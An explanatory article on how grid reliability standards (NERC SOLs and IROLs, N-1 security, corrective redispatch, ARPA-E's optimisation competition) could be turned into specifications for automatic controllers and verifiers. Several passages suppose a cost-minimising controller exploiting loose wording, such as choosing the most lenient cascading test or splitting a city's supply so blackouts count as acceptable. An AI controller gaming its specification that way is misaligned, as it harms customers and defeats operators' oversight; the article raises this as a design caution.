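Without capacitors, the 90 per cent requirement sets the limit, and operators would see low voltage well before a collapse. With capacitors, the city's voltage after the trip is a normal 101 per cent at 698 MW, but another 37 MW would cause a collapse. The 90 per cent requirement alone would let operators run within a megawatt of collapse, so the margin is the only real protection.

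The 698 MW figure also depends on the second half of the bank switching on. FAC-011-4 lets each coordinator specify which automatic actions a stability limit may depend on, but it rules out schemes that disconnect customers when voltage or frequency falls too low. The standard does not set the size of the margin. According to NERC, some coordinators subtract a percentage, some base the margin on an amount of load shedding, and others use no margin.

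### Who has to do what

Six standards divide the work between reliability coordinators and transmission operators, who run the individual networks.

| Standard | Main duties |
|---|---|
| FAC-011 | Coordinators write the method for setting SOLs and the criteria for IROLs |
| FAC-014 | Operators set SOLs. Coordinators set IROLs, and stability limits where an instability affects more than one operator or a neighbouring coordinator |
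| TOP-002 | Operators study the next day and plan for any SOL they expect to exceed |
| IRO-008 | Coordinators do the same for their wider area and reassess the grid at least every 30 minutes |
| TOP-001 | Operators reassess at least every 30 minutes, carry out their plans and never stay outside an IROL for longer than its Tv |
| IRO-009 | Coordinators prepare actions for each known IROL, up to load shedding, and end any breach within its Tv |

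FAC-011-4 also requires the control room's contingency list to include at least the single losses in category P1 of NERC's Table 1. After any of these, flows must be within emergency ratings, voltages within emergency limits and the grid stable. Coordinators may add other events, such as a stuck breaker, but for these the standard requires only that no instability, cascading or uncontrolled separation harms the wider grid. An operator can therefore meet the standard with a shorter list than planners must use.

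Planners once had to set their own SOLs. The original FAC standards, which FERC approved, required methods for setting limits in both planning and operations. The planning requirements overlapped with the planning standard TPL-001, and NERC withdrew them when new versions of the FAC standards, approved by FERC (2022), took effect in April 2024.

Planners no longer have to publish a separate set of limits. Under NERC's *Establish and Communicate System Operating Limits* (FAC-014-3), they must use ratings, voltage limits and stability criteria at least as strict as those in the coordinator's method, or explain why not. If their studies find instability, they must send operators and coordinators the corrective plan, the contingency that causes the instability and the conditions in which it occurs. An operator may therefore receive a description of the instability from which someone still has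 to calculate a numerical limit.

### When does a limit count as an IROL?

FAC-011-4 requires each coordinator to describe how it identifies IROLs but gives no criteria for doing so. In 2022 NERC and its regional bodies interviewed 16 of the 17 coordinators in the United States and Canada. NERC counted about 99 IROLs among them, with 44 at one coordinator and none at five. All five required a limit to affect an outside operator or coordinator before counting it as an IROL, and one of them did not consider even a large area of instability within its own territory sufficient.

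Some of the coordinators with IROLs also applied that test. One treated every stability limit as an IROL, and another counted only voltage stability limits and classed all thermal limits as ordinary SOLs. Yet 46 of the 99 IROLs were at least partly thermal. About half the coordinators used a threshold for lost customer load, ranging from 1,000 to 2,400 MW.

If the three lines carry 740 MW with the capacitor bank in place, the city's supply would collapse after a trip. A coordinator with a 1,000 MW threshold would still call the 698 MW limit an ordinary SOL. A coordinator that treats every stability limit as an IROL would have to end the breach within 30 minutes, disconnecting customers if necessary. FAC-011-4 sets no deadline for ending an SOL breach, so a program has a deadline to enforce only if the limit is classified as an IROL.

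Some of this variation reflects cost. NERC found references to IROLs in 16 standards, including those on cyber and physical security, so each new IROL brings extra duties. One coordinator said entities avoid IROLs because they "cost too much" in security measures and tree-cutting. Others use labels such as "SOL Plus" or "serious SOL", and NERC's reviewers believe some may do so to avoid those duties. A specification that copied the official list of IROLs would reflect this incentive.

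How to handle small collapses is also disputed. One coordinator told the reviewers that it is bad practice to disconnect 50 MW of customers in advance to avoid a possible local loss of 100 MW. If the contingency happens once a year on average, disconnecting those customers for an hour reduces expected undelivered energy only if the 100 MW outage would last more than about six months. NERC's *IROL Framework Assessment Report* (2018) supports leaving such cases to the local coordinator, provided that studies show in advance that the collapse will not spread.

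FERC's staff objected to that approach, and FERC had already warned that operators "do not always foresee the consequences" of exceeding these limits. The calculation above holds only if the study is right that the loss would stay within 100 MW. NERC's task force partly agreed, holding that any instability whose effects nobody can quantify should have an IROL.

The dispute left the standards largely unchanged. NERC also published a guideline, *Methods for Establishing IROLs* (2018), but by 2022 only two of the 16 coordinators had adopted any of its recommendations. The interviews took place before the 2024 standards took effect, but those standards still let each coordinator write its own criteria.

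### When the grid leaves the studied cases

In the three-line network without capacitors, the 461 MW limit assumes that all three lines are in service. If one is out for maintenance, a trip leaves only one line, and the limit falls to 231 MW. A table of conditions can include this case if somebody has studied it. NERC found one coordinator that analysed stability with everything in service but did not repeat the analysis for outages in day-to-day operation. Some coordinators had no process for reviewing their IROLs.

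A change in generation can be harder to notice. With the capacitor bank, the published limit is 698 MW. Suppose the power stations that support the voltage are off that day, and others without the same ability supply the same megawatts. If the voltage at that end is 5 per cent lower, the collapse point falls by almost 10 per cent, to 663 MW, because it depends on the square of the voltage. The city could then lose its supply while the operators are obeying the limit.

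Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect through power electronics, and NERC's reviewers say the models of their behaviour are underdeveloped. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to address the reliability risks from these plants. NERC's *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)* for operational studies would clarify that the study terms cover all generation needed for an adequate assessment, and would revise the data that operators must use when judging whether they have exceeded an SOL. Comments were open until 1 October 2025 (NERC, *Project 2025-03 Order No. 901 Operational Studies*, 2025).

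Storms can create conditions nobody has studied. NERC's reviewers describe a hypothetical case in which every check passes until bad weather takes five transmission elements out of service. The software then predicts overloads above 140 per cent of emergency ratings. There may be no published IROL for that configuration. The western grid had no recognised IROLs before the Southwest blackout of September 2011.

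Coordinators generally treat such a condition as if an IROL had been breached, but they measure the 30 minutes differently. One counts up to 15 minutes of study time towards the total, while another starts the clock only once a study has confirmed the danger. Some also question the deadline. If customers need power in freezing weather and power stations are already ramping and will end the breach after 35 minutes, a controller that enforced Tv strictly would disconnect customers to end it five minutes sooner.

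Real-time tools help operators account for these changes. Contingency analysis software recalculates flows and voltages from the measured state of the grid. Several coordinators also run voltage stability tools, generally every five to ten minutes, and several simulate in real time whether generators would stay in step. In the three-line network, such a tool would recalculate the limit to reflect the missing line or the lower voltage at the power stations.

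Offline studies still matter for two reasons. First, several coordinators have no stability tools in the control room and compare flows with limits from earlier studies, sometimes on a spreadsheet. FAC-011-4 expressly allows this. Second, even real-time tools depend on models that engineers built beforehand. These models must represent how customers' equipment responds to low voltage, how generators' controls behave and when relays will trip. Real-time models are often simpler than planning models, and some coordinators say the limits these tools produce are hard to validate.

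### Checking a number that came from a study

"Stay below 2,000 MW on this path" is about the easiest rule a program could check, since it needs one measurement and one comparison. What the study behind the number claims is a longer statement:

if the conditions w are in W_s and the flow F is at most 2,000 MW, then the grid remains stable and within its limits after every contingency c in C.

W_s is the set of conditions the study covered. A checker that tests only whether F is at most 2,000 MW does not check whether the grid is within W_s, and it assumes the study's conclusion is correct. Engineers may have simulated a few dozen points in W_s and judged that the points in between were safe.

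FAC-014-3 requires some of the missing information. With each stability limit or IROL, the coordinator must supply its value, the critical equipment, the critical contingencies, the type of instability, a description of the system conditions and, for an IROL, its Tv. A programmer could turn that record into conditions on the limit. For the three-line network, the rule would allow 698 MW only with three lines in service, the capacitor bank available and 230 kV at the power stations. Outside those conditions, the program would need another studied limit or a cautious default. But the standard does not require the coordinator to hand over the model or the simulations, so an outside checker could not repeat the study from the record alone.

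These conditions matter more when a controller is minimising cost. If its only constraint is to stay below 698 MW, it can shut down an expensive power station that provides voltage support, and it may choose a cheap combination of generators that nobody simulated.

NERC's 2024 report suggests dropping IROLs and instead requiring operators to show directly that the next contingency will not cause instability, cascading or uncontrolled separation. A specification written this way would state the required outcome instead of a fixed limit, and the verifier would need fast stability simulation to check each proposed schedule. Several coordinators already simulate stability in real time, but NERC's reviewers concluded that the available tools are too slow and need too much manual data entry for that use. The guarantee would still depend on the accuracy of the simulator's models.

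## Which actions may be counted on: preventive and corrective security

A flow limit applies before anything fails, but its value often depends on what operators can do afterwards. Running the three short lines at 800 MW is preventive security, which needs no action after a failure. Running them at 960 MW is corrective security, which relies on action within minutes. In the fuller N-1 formula, the only entry in A under preventive security is to do nothing.

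### Two forms of SCOPF

A SCOPF, the calculation that finds the cheapest schedule within the N-1 limits, comes in both forms. Let f(x) be the cost of schedule x, h_c(x) the flows when component c is out of service, and L the continuous ratings. The preventive form is:

minimise f(x), subject to h_c(x) ≤ L for every c in C.

In the corrective form, each failure c has its own follow-up schedule u_c, which the power stations move to once c has happened. The flows before any failure must still stay within L, and for every failure c:

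- h_c(x) ≤ E, where E is the short-term emergency rating
- h_c(u_c) ≤ L
- |u_c − x| ≤ Δ, where Δ is the furthest each power station can move in the time allowed.

*A Fast and Scalable Iterative Solution* (2024) sets a bound like Δ on generators and also includes load shedding among the follow-up actions.

In both forms, the operator chooses one schedule x before anything fails. The preventive form requires x to be safe after every failure without adjustment, whereas the corrective form requires only that, for each failure, some action makes the grid safe again. Any schedule that passes the preventive test also passes the corrective one, because doing nothing is always a possible action. The cheapest corrective schedule therefore never costs more than the cheapest preventive one.

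After a component fails, the operator must identify it, work out an action and carry it out, so it is not enough that a suitable action exists. Buxin She's (2026) survey of these methods, *Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems*, limits the actions to those possible with the information and time available. The possible actions also depend on the schedule x, because a power station already at full output cannot produce more.

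A remedial action scheme is preset logic that trips generators, sheds load or switches lines when it detects a particular failure. Such schemes can be classed as either preventive or corrective. NERC describes them as taking corrective actions, but She counts their settings as preventive because engineers choose them before the failure. For a verifier, the label matters less than whether the grid would still be safe if the scheme did not work.

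### The three lines at 960 MW

At 960 MW, each line carries 320 MW. When one trips, the other two carry 480 MW each, which is their 15-minute rating. The total must then fall by 160 MW, to 800 MW, within 15 minutes.

The lines carry whatever the city consumes beyond its own generation. The flow therefore falls only as fast as the city's power stations raise their output, while those at the far end reduce theirs to match. If the city's stations can add r megawatts per minute, and the first d minutes go on noticing the failure and sending instructions, the limit is

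F = 800 + r × (15 − d), up to a maximum of 960 MW.

| Rate at which the city's stations can add power | No delay | 5-minute delay | 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW per minute | 875 MW | 850 MW | 825 MW |
| 10 MW per minute | 950 MW | 900 MW | 850 MW |
| 20 MW per minute | 960 MW | 960 MW | 900 MW |

The network and ratings are the same throughout the table, so specifying only "corrective action permitted" does not determine the limit. The rate r depends on the power stations, but someone must choose d, and cautious and optimistic choices can lead to limits that differ by 100 MW.

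The city's stations also need 160 MW of spare capacity. A cost-minimising controller that ran them at full output would leave none, and the limit would fall back to 800 MW. The schedule and the spare capacity must therefore be calculated together.

Operators can do more than change generation. *An Accelerated-Decomposition Approach for Security-Constrained Unit Commitment with Corrective Network Reconfiguration* (2019) gives an example in which the loss of one line overloads a second. Opening the second line sends the power through the rest of the network and removes the overload at no extra cost. *Corrective Control to Handle Forecast Uncertainty* (2016) considers phase-shifting transformers and high-voltage DC links, which redirect power between paths. It also uses corrective action to handle forecast errors as well as outages.

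### Who relies on corrective action

If power from the far end costs €30 per megawatt-hour less than power from the city's own stations, importing 960 MW instead of 800 MW saves €4,800 an hour. According to *An Online Optimization Algorithm for Alleviating Contingencies in Transmission Networks* (2017), operators traditionally used preventive security but have moved increasingly towards corrective security because of such costs. But Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues write in *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022) that preventive models accurately represent how grids operate today.

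Part of this disagreement is about definitions. NERC's operating standards allow flows up to the emergency rating after a failure, and PJM's emergency rating lasts up to 24 hours. An operator who relies on that rating must still reduce the flow, but has hours to do so and can try again if the first attempt fails. With a 15-minute rating, the operator may have time for only one attempt.

German TSOs call the corrective approach "curative" redispatch. They already pay power stations to change their output before any failure, largely because the lines cannot carry all the northern wind power south within the N-1 limits. They have also planned "grid boosters", large batteries that would act in the minutes after a failure. TransnetBW, the TSO in the south-west, has planned a 250 MW one at Kupferzell. When a line fails, a battery in the south can feed in power while generators in the north reduce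 their output, so the lines can carry more power before the failure.

In the three-line network, a 160 MW battery in the city could replace the fast response from power stations. If the battery can discharge for an hour, the stations need to add only 2.7 MW per minute to take over before it is empty. If it is half charged when the line trips, they have 30 minutes and must add 5.3 MW per minute. The 960 MW limit therefore depends on the battery's charge, which a controller could run down by selling the energy earlier in the day. Once discharged, the battery is also unavailable for the next failure.

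### When the action fails

Suppose the flow is 960 MW, a line trips and the city's stations do not respond. The two remaining lines still carry 480 MW each when their 15-minute emergency rating expires, and they continue to heat up and sag. If one of them trips, the last line carries 960 MW, twice its emergency rating, and soon trips too, so the city loses all 960 MW. At 800 MW, the stations' failure to respond would do no harm, because each remaining line could carry its 400 MW indefinitely.

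The same event may disable both a line and the corrective action planned for its loss. For example, the signal to the power stations may travel along an optical fibre in the wire at the top of the line's own towers, so a storm that brings down a tower cuts both the line and the signal. The contingency list would show this as the loss of one line, so the specification also needs to record which response equipment is lost with it.

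A failed corrective action can have wider effects after a generator outage than after a line trip. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems*, which treats the failure of corrective action as a random event, points out that an ineffective redispatch after the loss of a generator leaves an energy mismatch. In an interconnected grid, a shortage of generation lowers the frequency everywhere, whereas an overload after a line trip initially affects only particular lines.

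*An Online Optimization Algorithm* warns that calculating the target schedule may also delay the response, and proposes a controller that skips this calculation. The controller changes generation step by step, using the cycles of the system that already sends generators regular adjustments, and accounts for what the generators can actually do in each cycle. It uses measured flows on the real network, instead of a simulation, to determine the effect of each step. This removes one source of error, but the controller still needs correct measurements and working communications.

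Some failures happen too fast for corrective action. As She points out, an acceptable final state does not prove that the grid will reach it safely. The long-line version of the three-line network, with the capacitor bank, could deliver at most 735 MW after a trip. Suppose it carries 780 MW and the city's stations can cut this to 690 MW in ten minutes. Both flows are within the thermal limits, and 690 MW is stable on two lines. A SCOPF that checked only line ratings and the final state would accept the schedule, but the city's voltage would collapse long before the stations responded.

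Another objection to corrective security is its complexity. A grid with 10,000 listed failures may need 10,000 different actions, each valid only for certain conditions, and control-room staff cannot rehearse them all. A solver may also respond to a single failure by moving hundreds of generators slightly, which has a low cost in the model but takes hundreds of instructions to carry out. Aravena and colleagues mention limits on the number of corrective actions among the features that researchers still need to model better.

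She concludes that a practical scheme must detect when no suitable action exists and specify a fallback. In the N-1 formula, this adds another layer:

for every c in C there is an action a, and for every way that a can fail there is a fallback b, such that the grid ends within L and the supply lost is no more than D.

For the three lines, the operator could disconnect customers as a fallback if the flow has not fallen enough by the tenth minute. If the first action failed completely at 960 MW, the operator would have to disconnect 160 MW. If D, the most load that may be disconnected, is 75 MW, the cap in NERC's footnote 12, the limit falls to 875 MW. If D is zero and there is no second source of power, the limit falls to 800 MW, the preventive limit.

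One fault can still stop both the first action and the fallback if their instructions go through the same control centre and communications network. Relays in the city that measure the flow themselves and disconnect customers after ten minutes would avoid this.

### One copy of the grid for each failure

The full corrective calculation includes a copy of the network equations for every failure, each with its own flows, voltages and generator outputs. In the full alternating-current (AC) model, each bus, or network node, has one equation balancing active power and another balancing reactive power. One network in the competition described below has 30,000 buses and 10,810 contingencies, so its full calculation has about 650 million balance equations.

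The linear approximation, called DC power flow although it describes an AC grid, is much easier to solve. It ignores reactive power and differences in voltage magnitude. *A Decomposition Algorithm for Large-Scale Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) explains that operators often use it because many real-time applications need an answer in about ten minutes. For the long lines without capacitors, the 600 MW flow would pass a DC check even though it ends in voltage collapse after a trip.

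Solvers make the problem smaller by decomposition and by filtering, which leaves out contingencies that do not affect the schedule. Under the DC approximation, an engineer can sometimes prove that one inequality makes another unnecessary. With the AC equations, filtering usually relies on a ranking of contingencies, as planners' studies do, so someone must check the omitted ones afterwards.

Decomposition splits the problem into a main calculation, which produces a schedule, and a separate calculation for each failure, which measures how badly the schedule performs. The main calculation then adjusts the schedule, and the process repeats. Researchers applied this to a linear corrective SCOPF in 1985 and to the full AC version in 1987. The 1987 method was not guaranteed to reach an answer because the AC equations are nonconvex, so a solver can settle on a schedule that no small change improves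 even though a much better one exists.

Aravena and colleagues describe two simplifications that come with guarantees. A convex relaxation replaces the set of acceptable schedules with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set is empty, no acceptable schedule exists, but a schedule inside it may still break the real limits. A convex restriction uses a simpler set that lies entirely within the acceptable one, so every schedule in it is acceptable, although it may exclude the cheapest. A safety check needs the restriction because admitting bad schedules can cause a blackout, while excluding good ones costs money.

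### The Grid Optimization Competition

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, ran a competition to test whether AC solvers could meet operators' deadlines. It awarded $9.24 million in prizes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Supporting ARPA-E Power Grid Optimization* (2024). The organisers ran all the teams' programs on their own computers, using the same data.

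Challenge 1, which finished in 2019, covered preventive security, with automatic controllers adjusting generators' output and voltage after each failure. It drew 27 teams. The final had 340 problems on 17 synthetic networks of up to 30,000 buses, and 12 problems on three confidential industry networks, the largest with 44,176 buses.

Each entry had two parts. Code 1 produced the schedule, with a limit of 10 minutes for real-time problems and 45 minutes for offline ones. Code 2 then calculated the state of the grid after every contingency, with two seconds allowed for each. For 10,810 contingencies that comes to six hours, 36 times the real-time limit for Code 1. In the first trial round, which had no limit, some codes ran for more than 90 hours. Contingencies can be checked in parallel, so an operator with enough computers could finish much faster.

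The three top teams all screened contingencies, split the work across processors and prepared a fallback in case their solver failed.

| Team | Method | Share of problems with the best-known solution |
|---|---|---|
| gollnlp | Approximates the cost of each contingency and updates the approximations in parallel | 58% |
| GO-SNIP | Starts with few contingencies and adds those that screening ranks as most important | 20% |
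| GMI-GO | Solves parts of the problem separately and adjusts them until they agree | About 5% |

On the problems where another team did better, gollnlp's cost was on average 0.15 per cent above the best known in the real-time division and 0.21 per cent above it in the offline division. *Solving realistic security-constrained optimal power flow problems* (Petra and Aravena, 2021) describes gollnlp's aim as finding good feasible solutions and leaves bounding the best possible cost to relaxations, so "best known" does not mean proven optimal.

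A good score does not prove that a schedule meets N-1 either. Voltage and generator limits were absolute, but line overloads and power imbalances only added penalties to the cost. The organisers chose this because an operator whose solver fails still needs the best schedule available. They also averaged the penalties over all contingencies. If an overload added $1 million to the score in normal operation, the same overload after one of 10,810 contingencies would add about $93. The steep penalties discouraged large violations, but a solver could still allow a small overload after one rare failure if that saved enough fuel, and a formal N-1 specification would reject the resulting schedule.

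Challenge 2 (2020–21) added adjustable transformers, demand that responds to price, and limits on how fast generators can change output. Some divisions also allowed solvers to switch lines in and out. During 2022 the organisers invited teams to improve the solutions to the final's 84 synthetic problems, with any hardware and no time limit. The teams improved all 84 solutions, but only four by more than 1 per cent, so the deadline had made little difference to the original results.

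Challenge 3 (2022–23) added schedules covering many time periods and was harder. ARPA-E's *Event 2* (2023) page reports that in a trial round in April 2023, the most reliable team produced feasible solutions for 171 of the 197 problems. For eight problems, neither the teams nor the organisers' benchmark found a feasible solution with a positive economic value within the time limit. Teams improved their codes before the final that September, but the trial shows why a controller needs a backup schedule in case its solver fails.

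Some of the work is now used in control rooms. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, SPP and MISO now use software that Pearl Street Technologies developed for the first two challenges.

### Faster solvers since 2025

Graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once, have made some of these problems much faster to solve. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, Pacaud, Nurkanović and colleagues (2025) solved a corrective AC problem with 500 buses and 256 contingencies in under three minutes. Knitro, a commercial solver, took more than three hours to find an equivalent solution. The result is impressive for corrective security, but the test is small, with 128,000 combinations of bus and contingency compared with 324 million for the competition's 30,000-bus network.

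Johnson, Lauinger and colleagues (2025) found in *ExaModelsPower.jl* that GPU solvers were up to 100 times faster than CPU solvers on problems with more than 20,000 variables, at tolerances down to 0.0001. Results varied on smaller problems or with tighter tolerances.

Such a tolerance may matter to a verifier. If it means 0.0001 at each bus, in the customary unit of 100 MW, each bus may be out of balance by 0.01 MW. These errors usually partly cancel, but if they all had the same sign on a 30,000-bus network, they would add up to 300 MW. A verifier should therefore recalculate the flows from the proposed schedule to a tighter tolerance, which is easier than finding the schedule.

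Machine learning could help in a different way, by predicting which unknowns matter. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the larger problems have billions of unknowns, but only a small percentage matter in the final solution. A model that identified them could save a solver much of its work. The laboratory also reports that Google DeepMind is training models on the competition's datasets. The competition itself gave learned methods little chance to show such savings, because teams could not see the final networks in advance or train on them.

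How much a verifier must trust a machine-learning model depends on what the model does. Researchers have trained neural networks to judge whether a grid is stable after a disturbance, and have applied reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to emergency load shedding. One researcher warns that a learned certificate of stability holds only within the conditions its developers validated, and wants tests to report the cases that a model wrongly classifies as secure. An error in such a model can lead directly to an unsafe action.

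A learned model that only filters contingencies is safer if a conventional program checks every contingency afterwards. Suppose the model wrongly dropped all three line outages in the three-line network. The solver would propose 1,200 MW, but the program would find the overload when it checked any one of the outages, and would reject the schedule.

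## Words the standards leave to judgment

A conventional program can catch an overloaded line by comparing the line's flow with its rating. Other terms in the reliability rules have no such test, so before a verifier can use them, someone has to supply a number, run a study, or decide whose loss of supply is acceptable.

| Term | Source | Who decides | What a program lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Credible", "reasonably possible" | Australia's National Electricity Rules | AEMO | A number: the lowest probability that counts |
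| "More severe System impacts" | NERC's planning standard | Each planner | A study that ranks outages |
| "Cascading" | NERC's glossary | Planners and reliability coordinators | A study of how far outages spread |
| "Reliable Operation" | US Federal Power Act, NERC's glossary | NERC and FERC, through the standards | A study, once someone has chosen the failures |
| "Local consequences" | EU System Operation Guideline | The TSO, unless its member state objects | A value choice: whether a blackout at home is acceptable |
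| "Adequate Level of Reliability" | Federal Power Act, NERC's own definition | NERC's board, and FERC when it approves standards | A value choice: which losses are worth preventing |

Some terms need more than one of these. The Guideline treats a blackout as local when there is "no risk" of its spreading beyond the control area. A TSO needs a study to predict whether the blackout would spread, and no simulation can show that the risk is zero.

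The Federal Power Act defines reliable operation as keeping equipment within its limits so that a sudden disturbance or an "unanticipated failure of system elements" will not cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. Read literally, this definition covers every combination of failures, and no grid could comply. The standards make the duty achievable by listing particular failures.

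Ranking outages as "more severe" requires a single scale of severity. If one outage loads a line to 120 per cent of its rating and another lowers a district's voltage to 88 per cent of nominal, a planner must decide which is worse before a program can rank them.

### "Reasonably possible" as a number

Let p(c | w) be the probability that contingency c strikes within the next hour under conditions w. The obvious translation of the Australian test is:

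c is credible if p(c | w) ≥ p*.

Someone then has to choose the threshold p*. AEMO's lightning decisions in 2017 give a rough range. Pairs of lines tripped together about once in 270 hours while reclassified, compared with once in 26,000 hours over the long run. A threshold between those rates would put a pair on the list during storms and take it off afterwards.

The same threshold would remove much of ordinary N-1. At one in 1,000 hours, a line that trips by itself once a year, or once in 8,760 hours, is no longer a credible loss. AEMO avoids this by generally treating the loss of any single item of plant as credible, so the formula needs a second clause:

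c is credible if c is the loss of a single item, or p(c | w) ≥ p*.

The first clause is a convention. In a June 2021 draft of its procedure for Western Australia, AEMO explains that some parts of a circuit are more likely to fail than others, but says it will classify the loss of any single circuit as credible "for simplicity".

The number also requires data that may not exist. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a pair trips together less than once in 26,000 hours, an analyst needs about nine years without a joint trip. The formula excludes evidence that is not a frequency, such as a crew's report of a cracked insulator.

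The Western Australian draft admits that kind of evidence. Under normal conditions, AEMO may also treat a "probable sequence of connected events" as credible, even if it removes several components. AEMO must obtain evidence that the sequence has occurred or could occur, and any one of these is enough:

- direct advice from the asset's owner or an expert
- AEMO's own experience and the historical frequency
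- its analysis of field measurements or asset data
- an earlier reclassification
- its analysis of any other relevant information.

A program can store an expert's advice as a signed entry and treat the contingency as credible from then on. This is easy to check, but the check only confirms that the entry exists. "Could occur" is a much weaker test than "probable", and the draft uses both for the same sequence.

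According to slides that AEMO prepared in December 2020, it could choose to leave out a single failure whose probability was "very low". Under the June 2021 draft, it must leave out a single failure whose possibility is "negligible". Neither version sets a numerical threshold. The usual example is a substation busbar, whose failure AEMO considers too unlikely to count. During certain maintenance work, the loss of the busbar becomes credible unless the network company advises that it will reduce the risk. The company decides which precautions are enough.

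### Cascading as a simulation

NERC's glossary defines cascading as an "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements" set off by an incident anywhere on the grid. It causes a "widespread electric service interruption" that cannot be stopped from spreading beyond "an area predetermined by studies". The definition sets no threshold for "widespread", and engineers choose the area in their own studies. If a study marks a whole city as the area an outage could reach, a blackout confined to the city arguably does not meet the definition.

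A programmer could replace the definition with a procedure:

1. Remove the components lost in contingency c and recalculate the flows.
2. Remove every line whose flow exceeds α times its emergency rating, and recalculate.
3. Repeat until no more lines trip.
4. Report a cascade if at least m components tripped after c, or if customers lost at least M megawatts.

Planners similarly often assume that a line trips once its simulated flow passes a set percentage of its emergency rating, commonly 125 per cent. For m and M, they could use ITC's test (three further trips, or one that disconnects 1,000 MW of customers) or the thresholds of 1,000 to 2,400 MW of lost load that some coordinators use to identify IROLs.

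Any flow above an emergency rating after a single loss already breaks the rules, so these choices matter most for the events that a coordinator adds to the list, such as a fault with a stuck breaker. After those events, the operating standard permits overloads unless cascading, instability or uncontrolled separation affects the wider grid.

Suppose such an event removes one of the three short lines while they carry 1,080 MW to a city with no power stations of its own. The other two then carry 540 MW each, 112.5 per cent of their emergency rating. If they trip, the city loses all its power. In a second event, an outage in a rural district pushes a neighbouring line to 130 per cent of its emergency rating. That line and two more trip in turn, each more overloaded than the last, and customers lose 150 MW.

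| Test for a cascade | City: two further trips, 1,080 MW lost | District: three further trips, 150 MW lost |
|---|---|---|
| Any further trip, with lines tripping above 125% | No | Yes |
| Three further trips, with lines tripping above 100% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 MW lost, with lines tripping above 100% | Yes | No |
| 2,400 MW lost, with lines tripping above 100% | No | No |
| ITC's criteria, with lines tripping above 100% | Yes | Yes |

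In the first row, the simulation ends with the city still supplied, so the "no" for the city depends on operators relieving two overloaded lines in less than 15 minutes. α also affects how much power may flow. If any further trip counts as a cascade, the limit for this event is 960 MW with α at 100 per cent and 1,200 MW at 125 per cent.

The procedure checks only for overloads. In the long-line version of the network, the city's voltage collapsed at 600 MW with no line near its rating, so the procedure would miss the collapse. The procedure also ignores the word "uncontrolled". If a remedial action scheme deliberately trips three generators to save the grid, a program that counts lost components will report a cascade unless the programmer excludes planned trips.

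ENTSO-E uses its Incident Classification Scale (ICS) to classify European grid incidents, including blackouts, after they happen. The *Proposed ICS Methodology Update* defines the type and scale of each incident with numerical thresholds. A programmer could apply these thresholds to simulated incidents, but would still have to decide which level of the scale a given contingency may reach.

### Whose loss is acceptable

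The US Congress required reliability standards to provide for an "adequate level of reliability" but did not define the phrase. When FERC certified NERC in 2006, it told NERC to propose a definition. NERC's *Definition of "Adequate Level of Reliability"* (2008) included the ability to meet customers' needs at all times, allowing for "reasonably expected" outages. A task force then revised the definition, and the revised version appears in NERC's *Informational Filing on the Definition of "Adequate Level of Reliability"* (2013).

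The new definition requires the grid to avoid instability and cascading, and to keep voltage and frequency within set ranges, after "predefined Disturbances", which are the more probable events, such as the loss of a circuit to lightning. After less probable events, operators must manage the damage and restore supply in a coordinated way. The task force wanted objective and measurable characteristics but concluded that the adequate level is "clearly not a single value". It observed that the local criteria of owners and operators had become the de facto standard.

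NERC excludes rare events for economic reasons. Without a finite scope, the investment needed would have no limit, and owners may have no economically justifiable protection against a tornado that destroys a whole corridor of lines. This reasoning involves a tradeoff between a cost that all customers share and a loss that only some of them suffer, but it does not specify how much cost a given loss justifies.

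NERC's planning table contains a more specific choice of this kind. In the wording of *Standard TPL-001-4 — Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, the loss of customers whom the failure itself cuts off is "acceptable" after any event except P0, in which nothing fails. Let Off(x, c) be the customers without supply after contingency c, and Fed(x, c) those whose only connection ran through the failed components. Leaving aside the exceptions, the rule becomes:

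Off(x, c) ⊆ Fed(x, c).

Suppose two lines, each able to carry 400 MW continuously, supply a city that uses 500 MW. If one fails, operators must keep the other from overloading by disconnecting 100 MW of customers who still have power, which exceeds the 75 MW cap in footnote 12. The planner could build a third line, or could open the link between the two halves of the city, which would leave each half dependent on one line. With the link open, a failure blacks out 250 MW, but the plan passes because every affected customer is in Fed(x, c).

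Most engineers would see that the second plan is worse for customers, and their regulators might reject it. An optimiser that can switch lines would choose it whenever it was cheaper, because the formula follows the rule's wording but omits the assumption that planners won't rearrange the grid to make a blackout acceptable. A cap on all lost load, whatever the cause, would fix this, though someone would have to decide where to set it.

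"Local consequences" has a similar weakness. Consequences count as local if they stay within one control area, so merging two TSOs would make some blackouts local without any change to the grid.

### The case for vague words

Vague terms have advantages. Precise rules can have flaws that show up only in practice. FERC, for example, objected to the six-month threshold for maintenance outages. A general term also covers things that did not exist when it was written. The Western Australian draft lets AEMO change its classifications to reflect new technologies and changes in how customers use power, without waiting for a new rule. And a single figure for the whole continent might suit a dense urban network but not a long line across a desert.

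The standards rely on a competent person to interpret these words and answer for the result. An automatic controller lacks that understanding. If its specification prohibits "cascading" without defining it, the programmer must still choose a test. A controller free to pick among the five tests for the city would do best with the one that requires 2,400 MW of lost load before an event counts as cascading.

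Engineers can keep much of the flexibility by making judgments in advance, as AEMO does with its published list of lines vulnerable to lightning. A person can review that list every few months, and a program can apply it every second. Where no one has made a judgment, the specification can adopt the strict reading. For the city, that means treating any further trip as a cascade and any flow above the emergency rating as a trip. This reduces capacity by up to 240 MW, which gives the operator a reason to get a proper study done.

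### Language models as translators

Language models can draft formal versions of written rules, and recent tests on other kinds of regulation show how often they make mistakes. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The rules came from German court decisions about solid white lines on roads. The researchers checked each translation by hand.

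| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model first identifies who must do what and describes the scene, then writes the rule | 15 of 20 | 25% |
| Model translates the ordinary wording directly, after 19 examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Model translates a simplified, more regular English version, after 19 examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |

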